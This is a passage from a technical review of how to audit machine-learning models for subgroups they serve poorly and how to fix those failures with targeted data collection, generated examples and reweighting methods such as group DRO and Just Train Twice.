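| Shortlist of 10 with correction, 100 new members each | 12 | 99% |

The last two rows assume that the group is on the shortlist. The 99% figure is practical only if the team can describe the shortlisted groups and look for their members directly, which takes 1,000 labelled examples, or 100 for each of the ten groups. With random collection, the team would need about 5,000 examples to find 100 members of just one group that makes up 2% of the data. The new examples also must not be used in the search. If the team keeps testing new candidates on the same confirmation set, one will eventually pass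 by luck.

Some groups are too small to measure accurately with any realistic test set. Kearns and colleagues prove that one sample can be enough to check a very large number of groups at once. If a group can be any combination of yes-or-no attributes, 20 attributes define about a million groups, but checking them all takes only about twice as many examples as checking the roughly one thousand groups defined by 10 attributes. But their measure of unfairness multiplies a group's gap from the average by its share of the population. With a limit of 0.01, a group with 20% of the population can be at most 5 percentage points from the average, while a group with 2% can be up to 50 points away. They include the group's share on purpose, because nobody can measure very small groups accurately.

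### Why the search itself can be too slow

A computer can check a million groups one by one, but 50 attributes define about 10¹⁵ groups, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second. Kearns and colleagues asked whether another method could avoid checking them all. They studied acceptance rates (how often a model answers "yes") and false positive rates.

They proved that this kind of auditing is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, some rule of a given type predicts a label better than a coin flip, and the task is to find a rule that also does so, perhaps by a smaller margin. An auditor can turn an audit into a learning problem by labeling each person with the model's decision and trying to predict that label from the person's attributes. If the model treats a group unusually, knowing who belongs to the group helps to predict the decision.

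Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants but only 20% of those in a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Predicting "rejected" for the group and "accepted" for everyone else is correct 62% of the time. The equivalence also holds in reverse, because any rule that predicts the decisions better than a coin flip picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate.

Computer scientists already had strong reasons to think this learning problem is hard. Kearns and colleagues used this to show that, under standard assumptions, no method can always complete the audit in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This holds for groups defined by combinations of attributes and for groups defined by whether a weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold.

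These worst-case results show that some data sets are hard, not that typical ones are. Methods such as logistic regression and neural networks often succeed on real data even though their problems are hard in the worst case. The equivalence applies to each data set separately, so a method that learns well on a team's data can also audit the team's model. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression for both training and auditing in an experiment with 18 protected attributes from a data set on crime in American communities. Their classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across the groups that a weighted sum of those attributes can define, and the overall error stayed low enough for the classifiers to be useful.

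A shortcut of this kind can find a failing group, but it can't prove that there are none. Small groups are again the easiest to miss. If the group in the example above had made up 2% of the population and still had a 20% acceptance rate, the prediction would have been right only 51.2% of the time. Kearns and colleagues' theorems don't cover overall error rates, but a team can apply the same idea to them by training a second model to predict which cases the first one gets wrong.

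### Can people tell what a discovered group has in common?

Researchers had often judged discovery methods by whether the images in a group looked alike. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could use the groups to form correct beliefs about a model. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without deliberately causing particular errors, and then looked for groups of photographs in which it missed an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli.

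They used Domino and a similar program called PlaneSpot. For comparison, they formed groups from randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience each saw 12 groups, with 20 images from each, and described where the network seemed to do badly. The students didn't know which method had produced which group.

The researchers checked each of the 180 descriptions against other photographs. For "broccoli on pizza", for instance, they looked for up to 40 pictures of broccoli on pizza and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on broccoli in general. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs. For 44 descriptions, they couldn't find the minimum of 15 matching photographs. Of the other 136, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors.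 Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Groups whose images looked more alike did not lead to more accurate descriptions. Among the descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the programs look for sets of images with many errors, they may select the few bad cases from a group on which the network does well overall. A person who sees ten missed giraffes behind fences may blame the fences, although the network finds most other giraffes behind fences.

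The three students who described each group also disagreed. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the two programs, and for 30% they gave three different descriptions.

A team that acted on these descriptions without checking them would have collected data for the wrong group about a quarter of the time with Domino and half the time with PlaneSpot. These figures are rough. With 15 to 40 photographs per description, the standard error of the network's accuracy is about 8 to 13 points, so chance could easily move a description across the 20-point line. Some descriptions counted as incorrect may also have named groups with real but smaller gaps. The students had no special knowledge of the subject, unlike a radiologist looking at X-rays, and they couldn't look up further images to test their ideas, though several asked to see more examples.

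### Tests on groups that researchers already know

Most benchmarks test whether a program can find groups that researchers have already identified. Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE, their method for models that base their predictions on a list of concepts, with five others: Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight, plain k-means clustering and HiBug2, which measures a model's performance on combinations of automatically generated concepts.

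They used four data sets, each with two known groups. In Waterbirds, the groups were waterbirds on land backgrounds and landbirds on water backgrounds. In CelebA, where the task was to tell men from women, they were women with heavy make-up and blond men. MetaShift has photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors, so the groups were outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. The researchers created the groups by colouring most pairs of ones red, which left few uncoloured pairs of ones, and by making pairs of twos rare.

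For each known group, the researchers picked the discovered group that matched it best, took that discovered group's ten strongest members, and counted how many came from the known group. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, for concept-based models whose two stages they trained one after the other.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78 | 92 | 82 | 95 |
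| Domino | 72 | 63 | 70 | 44 |
| GEORGE | 22 | 49 | 83 | 17 |
| HiBug2 | 20 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| k-means | 11 | 17 | 21 | 5 |
| Spotlight | 5 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

Konforti and colleagues suggest that Spotlight did badly because high loss alone doesn't separate one kind of failure from another. A group's ten most typical examples can also make it look like a closer match to a known group than it is. On Waterbirds, 72% of Domino's top ten came from the known group, but only 17% of the matched group as a whole did.

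CB-SLICE had two advantages that make its lead hard to interpret. First, the researchers gave the models concepts that included those defining the known groups, such as the background on Waterbirds, blond hair on CelebA and the colour red on MNIST-Sum. A team that hasn't identified its failing group may not have the right concept on its list. Second, CB-SLICE groups only the misclassified examples, which Konforti and colleagues think is probably why it succeeded. Failing groups are overrepresented among errors, so even ten errors picked at random would usually include some of their members. The comparison doesn't include a random baseline of this kind, although Johnson and colleagues' study shows how useful one is.

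The best score on each data set was between 53% and 75% for ordinary networks, on which CB-SLICE can't run. These scores make the methods look better than they are, because they don't count false alarms and because the researchers used the known groups to decide which discovered group to score. A team searching for an unidentified group might have up to 20 candidates and would have to examine them all to tell which one matters.

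Groups that nobody has identified don't affect the scores. CB-SLICE found some plausible groups of this kind. One group in MNIST-Sum consisted of cases where the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and so gave a total of 5 instead of 6. Konforti and colleagues could judge such groups only by looking at them.

Planted groups might be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers tend to create them with one clear cause. The comparison doesn't show whether they are, because CB-SLICE scored higher on the planted groups in MNIST-Sum than on CelebA, Domino scored lower, and the two tasks differ in many other ways. Known natural groups may also be easier to find than those nobody has identified yet.

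### Groups that look fine in the test data

A fairer test hides the group labels until the search is over. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, ran such a test on Waterbirds. The searches used the bird labels but not the background labels, and each selected about a tenth of either the landbirds or the waterbirds. Mansouri then fixed the selection rule and applied it once to test images that the searches had not used, as in the confirmation step described above.

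One search simply looked for high loss. It chose landbirds in three of five runs and waterbirds in the other two, and landbirds on water made up 58% of its selections on average. The waterbird runs included no landbirds, so if each run counts equally, landbirds on water made up about 97% of the selections in the other three. In those three runs, the search selected almost nothing but one of the known failing groups, without any information about backgrounds. It may have done better than Spotlight because it searched each class of bird separately.

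Mansouri's main search instead selected birds for which little evidence about the type of bird remained after allowing for the background, whether or not the model classified them correctly. It represented the background by the difference between CLIP's scores for "water" and "land". The model classified 98.8% of the selected group correctly, and 97% of the group were landbirds on land.

This result doesn't show that the method can identify groups at risk. A search that used a random direction instead of the water–land one did about as well on Mansouri's measure, and 94% of its selections were landbirds on land. The measure is low whenever the model is very confident, so both searches may have found easy cases. Mansouri did not test whether the selected birds were unusually sensitive to a change of background.

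A group with high accuracy can still deserve attention. In a separate experiment, Mansouri trained five networks on Waterbirds, and on average they classified 92% of the waterbirds on water correctly. Mansouri then cut out these birds and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on other pictures of water but 40.6% on pictures of land. If every waterbird in a team's audit set were on water, the team would see only the 92%, and searching through the errors would not reveal the low accuracy on land. Mansouri could measure the problem by making new images, but first had to decide that the background was worth changing.

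## Once a failing group is known, does collecting more of its data help?

A developer who knows which group is failing can look for more examples of it instead of collecting data at random. The most direct test of Kim and colleagues' 2018 claim compares these two options. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) made some kinds of image rare in a training set, added new images chosen in three ways, and measured accuracy on the rare kinds.

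### Random and targeted images

The researchers used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. Aquatic mammals, for example, include beavers and dolphins. The model only had to name the broad class. In each class, the researchers removed three quarters of the training images from the subclass on which an earlier model had done worst. This left about 50 images of beavers, compared with 200 of each other aquatic mammal. The researchers set aside another 40% of the original training images as a pool to add from later.

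To choose images from the pool, the researchers tested the model on a validation set and, for each class, fitted a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images the model got right from those it got wrong. The further an image lies on the "wrong" side of the boundary, the more it resembles the model's past mistakes. The method needs class labels but no subclass labels. The researchers also compared the direction towards the "wrong" side with captions such as "a photo of a beaver", and the caption for the rare subclass was the best match in 80% of the classes.

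They added the same number of images per class in each of three ways: at random, by picking those on which the model was least confident, or by picking those furthest along the direction of failure. The last method gave the highest accuracy on the rare subclasses and did slightly better overall. With 100 extra images per class, overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.2% with random images, 71.6% with low-confidence images and 72.0% with images chosen by direction.

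Each rare subclass makes up a fifth of its class in the test set. If the model did equally well on the other subclasses with random images and with images chosen by direction, the overall difference of 0.8 percentage points would come from a difference of about 4 points on the rare ones.

The result supports only the weak reading of the 2018 claim, that untargeted data may be a poor use of a budget, because it ranks the three methods without showing that random images failed to help. The random images also included more of the rare subclasses than a real team could expect. Jain and colleagues describe making the subclasses rare only in the training set, so about 20 of every 100 images drawn from the pool would be beavers, while a team that collected more images in the training set's proportions would get about six.

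In a second experiment, the researchers did not plant the failing groups. They trained a model on a fifth of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, and the directions of failure corresponded to black dogs and white cats on grass. Adding 100 images per class along these directions again helped the failing groups more than adding random or low-confidence images. However, this test favours the method because the researchers used the same embeddings to choose the extra images and the test images. CIFAR-10 has no labels for such groups, so they measured accuracy on the test images that best matched the group's caption.

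The researchers did not expect extra data to help every group that the method finds. In a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with random noise added to some images, the model did worse on the noisy images, which they considered simply hard. That explanation is doubtful because noisy images made up 10% of the training set but half of the test set, so they were underrepresented as well as hard. A developer can't easily tell which of these causes the errors without adding some examples and measuring the result.

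### How much of the training set should a small group get?

Rolf and colleagues studied how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training set. They extended Chen and colleagues' learning curve with a term for the other groups' data:

error on g = σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + floor

n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the number from all groups. Only the group's own examples reduce the first term of the error, while examples from any group reduce the second. The constants σ² and τ² set the size of each term, and p and q set how quickly each one shrinks.

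Suppose age and blood pressure affect the risk of a disease in the same way at two hospitals, but patients at the second have a higher baseline risk. A model can learn the effects of age and blood pressure from either hospital's records, but it can learn the second hospital's baseline risk only from its own records. Rolf and colleagues analyze a linear model of this kind and find that a group's error has one term that shrinks with 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples from that group, and another that shrinks as the total number of examples grows.

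They then ask which mix of groups gives the lowest average error for a training set of fixed size. The total n is the same for every mix, so the second term and the floor don't affect the answer. If p is the same for all groups, the best share for each group is proportional to

(the group's share of the population × its σ²)^(1/(p+1)).

Because the exponent is less than 1, it brings the shares closer together. If σ² is also the same for all groups and p is ½, a group with 2% of the population should get about 7% of the training examples. This mix is best for the average even without giving the small group extra weight.

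Each further example from a group helps less than the one before. In a random sample of 10,000, suppose the small group has 200 examples and the majority has 9,800. One more example from the small group lowers that group's error 343 times as much as one more from the majority lowers the majority's. The small group counts for only 1/49 as much in the average error, so its extra example lowers the average seven times as much as the majority's does.

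On the curve from the earlier worked example, raising the group's share from 2% to 7% of 10,000 examples would cut its error from 26.2% to 16.3%. The error on everyone else would rise by less than a tenth of a point, and the average would fall from 8.4% to 8.3%. Going well past 7% would raise the average again, which is why spending the whole budget on the small group led to a higher average error than random collection in that example.

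This argument can fail when the groups differ in more than size. A small group whose σ² is much lower than the majority's may need less than its population share, because adding more of its examples would improve the model little. Real groups do differ. Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five data sets, with separate constants for each group. In one data set, the task was to classify photographs of animals and vehicles by whether the subject travels by air or on land. Nearly all of the improvement for a group came from its own images, and doubling them shrank the first term by about 30%.

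For book reviews, by contrast, doubling the number of history reviews shrank the first term for history by only 5%, while doubling the total number of reviews shrank the second term by 23%. A team with such data could collect reviews of almost any kind of book. The researchers warn against reading much into individual estimates, because a range of constants can fit the same results.

A more robust finding, which doesn't depend on the formula, came from varying the mix while keeping the training set the same size. The average loss stayed nearly flat over a wide middle range of group shares, while the losses on individual groups often changed considerably. Developers can therefore often shift data towards a failing group without raising the average loss much.

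The law also assumes that more data of any kind can only help, but Rolf and colleagues found an exception with skin photographs. Their full training set had 16,965 images, including 7,401 from one study that contained only harmless lesions. When they left that study out, the model's score on patients from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

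### Collecting from the worst group first

A team doesn't need to know the best mix in advance. It can let the model's results decide what to collect next:

1. Train a model on the existing data.
2. Measure its error on each known group, using examples held back from training.
3. Collect the next batch from the group with the highest error.
4. Retrain, measure every group again, and repeat until the budget runs out.

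In *Adaptive Sampling to Reduce Disparate Performance*, Abernethy and colleagues (2020) studied collecting data adaptively from the lowest-performing group. According to Rolf and colleagues' summary, this can increase accuracy on whichever group is worst served. The procedure needs a group label for each example and enough test examples to rank the groups correctly. With 20 test examples per group, a team would often spend its budget on a group that scored lowest by chance.

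The procedure can also waste money on data that barely helps, because it selects groups by their current error rate, regardless of how much of that error more data could remove. Suppose groups A and B each have 400 examples and a 20% error rate, but with unlimited data A's error would fall to 5% and B's only to 19%. If A's error follows 0.05 + 3/√n, where n is its number of examples, another 400 examples reduce it to 15.6%. Group B then remains the worst group and receives the rest of the budget, although its error can fall by only one more percentage point.

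Slice Tuner, a tool that Tae and Whang described in 2021, estimates a learning curve for each group and uses the curves to calculate how many examples to buy from each within a budget, in order to lower both the average loss and the differences in loss between groups. It updates the curves as new examples arrive, because early estimates are rough and data for one group can change the error on another. In the example above, B's curve is almost flat, so Slice Tuner should spend more on A.

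How well this works depends on the curves, but an experiment by Rolf and colleagues shows that even rough ones can help. They took a pilot sample of 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews, fitted a curve for each genre, and calculated the mix that should minimize error on the worse-performing genre. They then trained new models on fresh samples of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. At every size, the calculated mix gave a lower worst-group error, on average, than either an equal split or the genres' natural proportions, without raising the average error.

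But the recommended mix varied widely between the ten repetitions. The share recommended for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new sample of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. A pilot sample can be good enough to plan the collection of about as much data again, but a team that wants eight times as much would do better to collect it in stages, refitting the curves after each.

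### What the companies did after Gender Shades

A repeat audit of the companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had studied provides a test outside the laboratory. Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the companies' services again in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the error rates in per cent.

| Service | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
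|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |

Error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points in a little over a year at the companies named in the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested services from Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, and found that they misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. These high error rates make it less likely that the whole industry had improved, and suggest that being named in the audit mattered.

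It is less clear how much of the improvement came from new data. *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition* (Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern, 2023) reports that the companies themselves credited their efforts to collect more diverse training data. But they could have changed their models in other ways at the same time, and nobody outside the companies could compare versions that differed only in the data. The companies also knew about the portraits from the first audit, so they had strong reason to check their new versions on similar faces before releasing them. The results show that a company can greatly reduce a group's error once somebody has named the group, but they are weaker evidence that the extra data caused the reduction.

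### Adding one racial group at a time

Hong and colleagues isolated the effect of the data in a laboratory version of the same situation, using models that judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Each model's training data started with faces from a single racial group, and the researchers then added people from either that group or one other. They repeated this for every pair of groups in three face datasets, with three types of model. They scored each model by the probability that it rated two photographs of the same person as more alike than two photographs of different people.

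Adding people from any group raised the score for every group, including groups absent from the training data. This is further evidence against the strong reading of the 2018 claim. The result also differs from the hospital results, in which extra patients sometimes seemed to make a model worse for some groups, perhaps partly because the score doesn't depend on a cut-off. A company that sets one cut-off for all groups could still see more false matches in one of them.

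Across all the collections and models, the group that started with the lowest score improved most when the researchers added people from that group. This wasn't true of every missing group. In the largest collection, BUPT, adding African or Caucasian faces (the collection's own labels) raised the scores for Asian and Indian faces more than adding Asian or Indian faces did. In another collection, VMER, a group's own faces always helped it most.

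Hong and colleagues suggest that framing may explain the result on BUPT. Many of its Asian and Indian training photographs show the face larger in the frame than the test photographs do, so they may prepare a model less well for the test. But the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for this. The race labels are also a weak point, because BUPT's makers assigned them using nationality and the output of Face++, one of the services in the Gender Shades audit.

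Extra data could also widen the gap between groups. On BUPT, adding Caucasian faces increased the difference between the best and worst scores. Scores for Caucasian faces were already the highest, even when the initial training set contained none, and the added data raised them further. No group's scores fell, so whether this counts as harm depends on whether a team cares about the gap or about the error on the worst-served group.

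On VMER, adding 200 people from the test group helped more than adding 200 from another group, but this advantage shrank as the initial training set grew. The dataset had too few people to test whether the advantage would eventually disappear. The experiments also started from an extreme case, a training set with only one racial group. Adding a group probably helps less when the training set already includes some of its members.

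### When a group's share makes no difference

The strongest evidence against targeting comes from Alloula and colleagues, who raised a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% and found anything from no effect to a strong one. The usual explanations didn't predict which groups would respond, so the researchers proposed the latent separation hypothesis, which holds that a group's share matters to the extent that the model's features differ between that group and everyone else.

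A simple experiment with handwritten digits illustrates this. Researchers trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, and coloured some digits red and others green. Colour has nothing to do with the answer, so a network can represent a red 3 and a green 3 the same way, and a rule it learns from green digits also works for red ones. But a network trained only on digits above 5 has never learned that a 3 is odd. When the researchers reduced the share of low digits in the training data, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply, whereas changing the share of red digits had almost no effect.

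They measured separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They compared groups only among examples with the same true answer, such as healthy men with healthy women, so that a difference in disease rates would not count as separation. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits.

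Their theorem covers two models that use the same features and differ only in the last layer, because their developers trained that layer on different mixes of groups. If the distance between the groups' features is at most ε, then

change in accuracy on a group ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

If the features of sick men and sick women are nearly the same, any rule based on those features must treat them nearly alike, so each group's accuracy stays within ε of the overall accuracy. This holds for both models, which gives the factor of 2. For instance, if the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix could not move a group's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

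The theorem shows that the mix can't matter much when the distance is small, but it doesn't show that the mix will matter much when the distance is large. At a distance of 0.17, the limit on the mix's effect is 34 points, which rules out very little.

Whether the theorem holds also depends on how accuracy is measured. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size are sick, and the features reveal nothing about illness or group. The distance is then zero. A model trained only on the first group would call everyone sick and be right about 90% of that group, while one trained only on the second would call everyone healthy and be right about 10% of the first group. Both would be right half the time overall, so the theorem would wrongly imply that each group's accuracy is the same under both models. The bound holds for balanced accuracy, which gives sick and healthy people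 equal weight and which Alloula and colleagues used in their experiments. A team that tracks ordinary error rates should also check whether the illness is equally common in each group.

In X-rays, skin photographs and online comments, models tended to be more sensitive to a group's share of the training data when the groups' features were more separated. The groups that differed most in their features were generally defined by how the image was made, such as the angle of an X-ray, rather than by age or sex. The pattern also appeared when the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. In those tests, changing the mix of groups had up to ten times as large an effect as when they retrained only the last layer.

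To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, the researchers trained a network with a penalty for separating groups. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average gain in accuracy from raising a group's share from 0% to 100% fell from one percentage point to about zero. This fits the hypothesis, but a one-point change is too small to be conclusive.

For two large models that other researchers had already trained on more than a million medical images each, the hypothesis and the measured distances suggested that balancing the data by type of X-ray would matter more than balancing it by sex or ethnicity. As predicted, balancing by X-ray procedure or angle raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race did little.

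These experiments kept the total number of examples fixed, so a group that gained nothing from a larger share of the data might still gain from a larger training set. If the group's features are like everyone else's, randomly collected data should help it about as much as targeted data. A team could then spend its money on whichever examples are cheapest to collect and label accurately.

The method also has practical limits. Measuring the distance requires group labels, and small samples tend to make groups look further apart than they are. The smallest group in the skin photographs had only 60 images. The result also depends on how people define the groups. A model that is insensitive to the share of patients recorded as "non-white" may still be sensitive to the share of one ethnic group within that category. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse their findings to justify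 not investing in data about marginalized groups.

### Generated examples

When real examples of a group are hard to find, a team can try generating artificial ones. Jain and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10. They gave captions of the failing groups to an image generator, produced 100 pictures per class, and retrained the model's last layer with them. They report better results on the failing groups, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. Pictures made from neutral captions also lowered it, to 78.4%, so more than half of the loss came from using generated pictures at all.

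*Targeted Data Generation* (2023), by He, Ribeiro and Khani, applies the idea to text and is motivated by the same concern as the 2018 claim. The method looks for difficult groups of texts and estimates how much new examples would help each group and how much they might harm the model's performance on other texts. A language model then writes examples for the most promising groups, and a person checks them.

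*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) automated the whole process. Its program trains a classifier, then clusters the training texts by meaning and by the classifier's predictions. In each cluster, it looks for labels that are rarer than in the data as a whole. If nearly all the reviews about one company are positive, for example, the cluster has too few negative ones. The program picks the negative reviews in that cluster on which the classifier does worst, and a language model rewrites them with different sentences and names. A filter keeps the versions that differ most in wording but get a similar prediction from the classifier. The program adds these to the training set and repeats the process over eight rounds of training.

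Rao and colleagues compared this with rewriting randomly chosen texts and with rewriting texts from the rarest labels overall. The table shows the worst group's percentage accuracy on three classification tasks.

| Texts rewritten | Disaster tweets | Business reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.0 | 77.0 | 53.7 |
| Rare labels | 67.5 | 78.8 | 55.6 |
| Found by AIA² | 71.8 | 80.9 | 57.7 |

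Targeting did better than random rewriting on all three, by 0.8 to 4.0 points. It also beat group DRO on all three, by 0.3 to 4.2 points, even though group DRO used the true group labels and AIA² did not. But some of these differences are based on few test examples. The business reviews had 1,509 test examples in ten groups, about 150 per group, so targeting's 2.1-point lead over rewriting rare labels amounts to about three reviews in an average-sized group. Averaging the scores over five training runs reduces the effect of luck in training, but not the effect of having so few test examples.

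Unlike collecting new examples, rewriting can also multiply labelling errors. The program starts from the texts with the highest loss, and d'Eon and colleagues found that most such reviews in their data had the wrong label. A rewritten review keeps the label of the original, so one mislabelled review can become several. The filter doesn't compare the label with the text, so it may let these through. Rewriting also can't add much that the existing examples lack. If a training set contains ten reviews by people who write in a particular dialect, a language model that hasn't learned the dialect can produce hundreds more without adding any new expressions for the classifier to learn.

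### Consent and privacy

Collecting real examples of a group can impose on its members. Suppose a group of 20,000 people lives in a city of a million. A team that wants photographs of 1,000 members needs one in every 20 of them, whereas a random sample of 1,000 residents would involve one person in every 1,000. The team must also record who belongs to the group, and members may not want to give a company that information.

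Rolf and colleagues warn that careless targeting can place an undue burden of surveillance on a group or bypass its members' consent. People may also have good reasons to refuse to contribute data. For example, better face recognition for a group helps its members unlock their phones but also makes them easier to identify in a crowd. If only those who trust the company take part, the new examples may differ from the rest of the group in ways that matter to the model, introducing a new selection bias.

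Some failures, such as those caused by biased labels, would remain even if everyone agreed to take part. Rolf and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning when the recommended share of training examples from a group is far larger than the group's share of the population. The recorded features may describe that group badly, and better features might achieve more with the data the team already has.

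## Can training favour failing groups without being told which they are?

A team that can't get more examples of a failing group can give the existing ones more weight in training, which is known as reweighting. This is straightforward when every training example has a group label. Several methods try to do it without labels, usually by giving extra weight to the examples on which the model does worst.

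### Group DRO and its need for labels

Group DRO, the method that GEORGE applies to its clusters, replaces the average loss of standard training with the loss of the worst group:

choose the model with the lowest value of: maximum over groups g of (average loss on the training examples from g)

During training, the program raises the weight of whichever groups have a high loss. This requires a group label for every training example, but the finished model doesn't need group labels.

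*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on three data sets with very small groups. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA's hair-colour task, 1,387 of the 162,770 faces are of blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a model can use these words as a shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

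| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, usual settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Standard, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero for every group and reweighting it had little effect. Stopping training early leaves some errors in the training set. With standard training, these errors are mostly in the small groups, but with group DRO they aren't. Group DRO then lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

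### Training on the worst-off examples

Without group labels, a program can't calculate any group's average loss, but it can calculate an upper limit on it. A group that makes up at least 2% of the data can't have a higher average loss than the 2% of examples with the highest losses. Lowering the loss on those examples therefore lowers the limit for every group of that size or larger, whoever is in it.

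Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a smoother version of this idea. Their program minimizes the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

where η is a threshold. Examples with a loss below η don't count at all, and those far above it count the most. They prove that a suitable version of this objective limits the loss of every group above a chosen size, so the team has to guess only how small the smallest group might be.

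The limit can be too high to be useful. In the earlier example of 10,000 training examples, the model has a 26% error rate on a group that makes up 2% of the data and an 8% error rate on everyone else. If it errs on its training examples at these rates, it gets 52 of the group's 200 examples wrong and 784 of the other 9,800. The worst-off 2% would then be 200 examples, all of them mistakes, so the limit on the group's error rate would be 100%. Only about 12 of those 200 examples would come from the group if the model's mistakes on it were no worse than its mistakes on everyone else. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be loose in this way.

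They also worried about companies that retrain a model on data from its own users. People the model serves badly tend to leave, so the next round of data contains fewer of them and the model gets worse for those who remain. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under standard training, small chance differences grew until one group had almost vanished from the data after 500 rounds. The failing group did worse even though the company collected new data in every round. Training on the worst-off examples kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%.

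Hashimoto and colleagues then built programs that suggest the next word as someone types, and had 1,000 crowd workers use them to copy out tweets. When the tweets were in African-American English, the new training method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly for tweets in standard American English. They warn against using the method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the examples it favours may not belong to the groups that need protection. The method also gives the most weight to outliers and wrong labels.

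### A second model that sets the weights

A random labelling mistake has little in common with other mistakes, whereas a failing group's errors may share a pattern. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use this difference to decide which errors deserve extra weight. They train two models in turn:

1. The main model learns to minimize the weighted loss on the training examples.
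2. A second model, the adversary, sees each example's features and correct answer and gives it a score between 0 and 1. It learns to give high scores where the main model's loss is high.
3. The program turns the scores into new weights, and the main model trains again.

The weight of example i is 1 + n × (score of i) / (sum of all scores), where n is the number of examples. Every weight is at least 1. The average weight is always 2, so the adversary can raise one example's weight only by lowering others.

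On the small tabular datasets in these experiments, the best adversary was a linear model, which bases its score on a weighted sum of the features. It can give more weight to all high earners with little education, for example, but it can't single out scattered mistakes. A more flexible adversary could find more complicated groups, but it might also pick out individual outliers. Kearns and colleagues' audits similarly look for a simple rule that predicts where a model treats people differently.

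Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on census incomes, law school admissions and predictions of reoffending. They removed protected attributes such as race and sex from the data and used them only to measure the results. The score of the worst-served group rose on all three data sets, and the overall score rose on two. The method did worse when the training labels contained errors. One-sided errors in one group's labels are a particular danger, because they form the kind of pattern the adversary is trained to find.

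### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler method:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early enough that it still gets many training examples wrong.
2. List those examples.
3. Train a second model on the full data set, with each listed example repeated several times.

They compared it with a basic version of worst-fraction training and with group DRO. Their fourth data set, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

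| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Worst-fraction training | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed three quarters of the gap between standard training and group DRO. It may do better than worst-fraction training because its list stays fixed. Worst-fraction training rechooses its examples at every step, and on Waterbirds the share of them that were waterbirds on land fluctuated. When Liu and colleagues updated the list in Just Train Twice every 10 passes through the data instead of every 50, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% rather than 88.6%.

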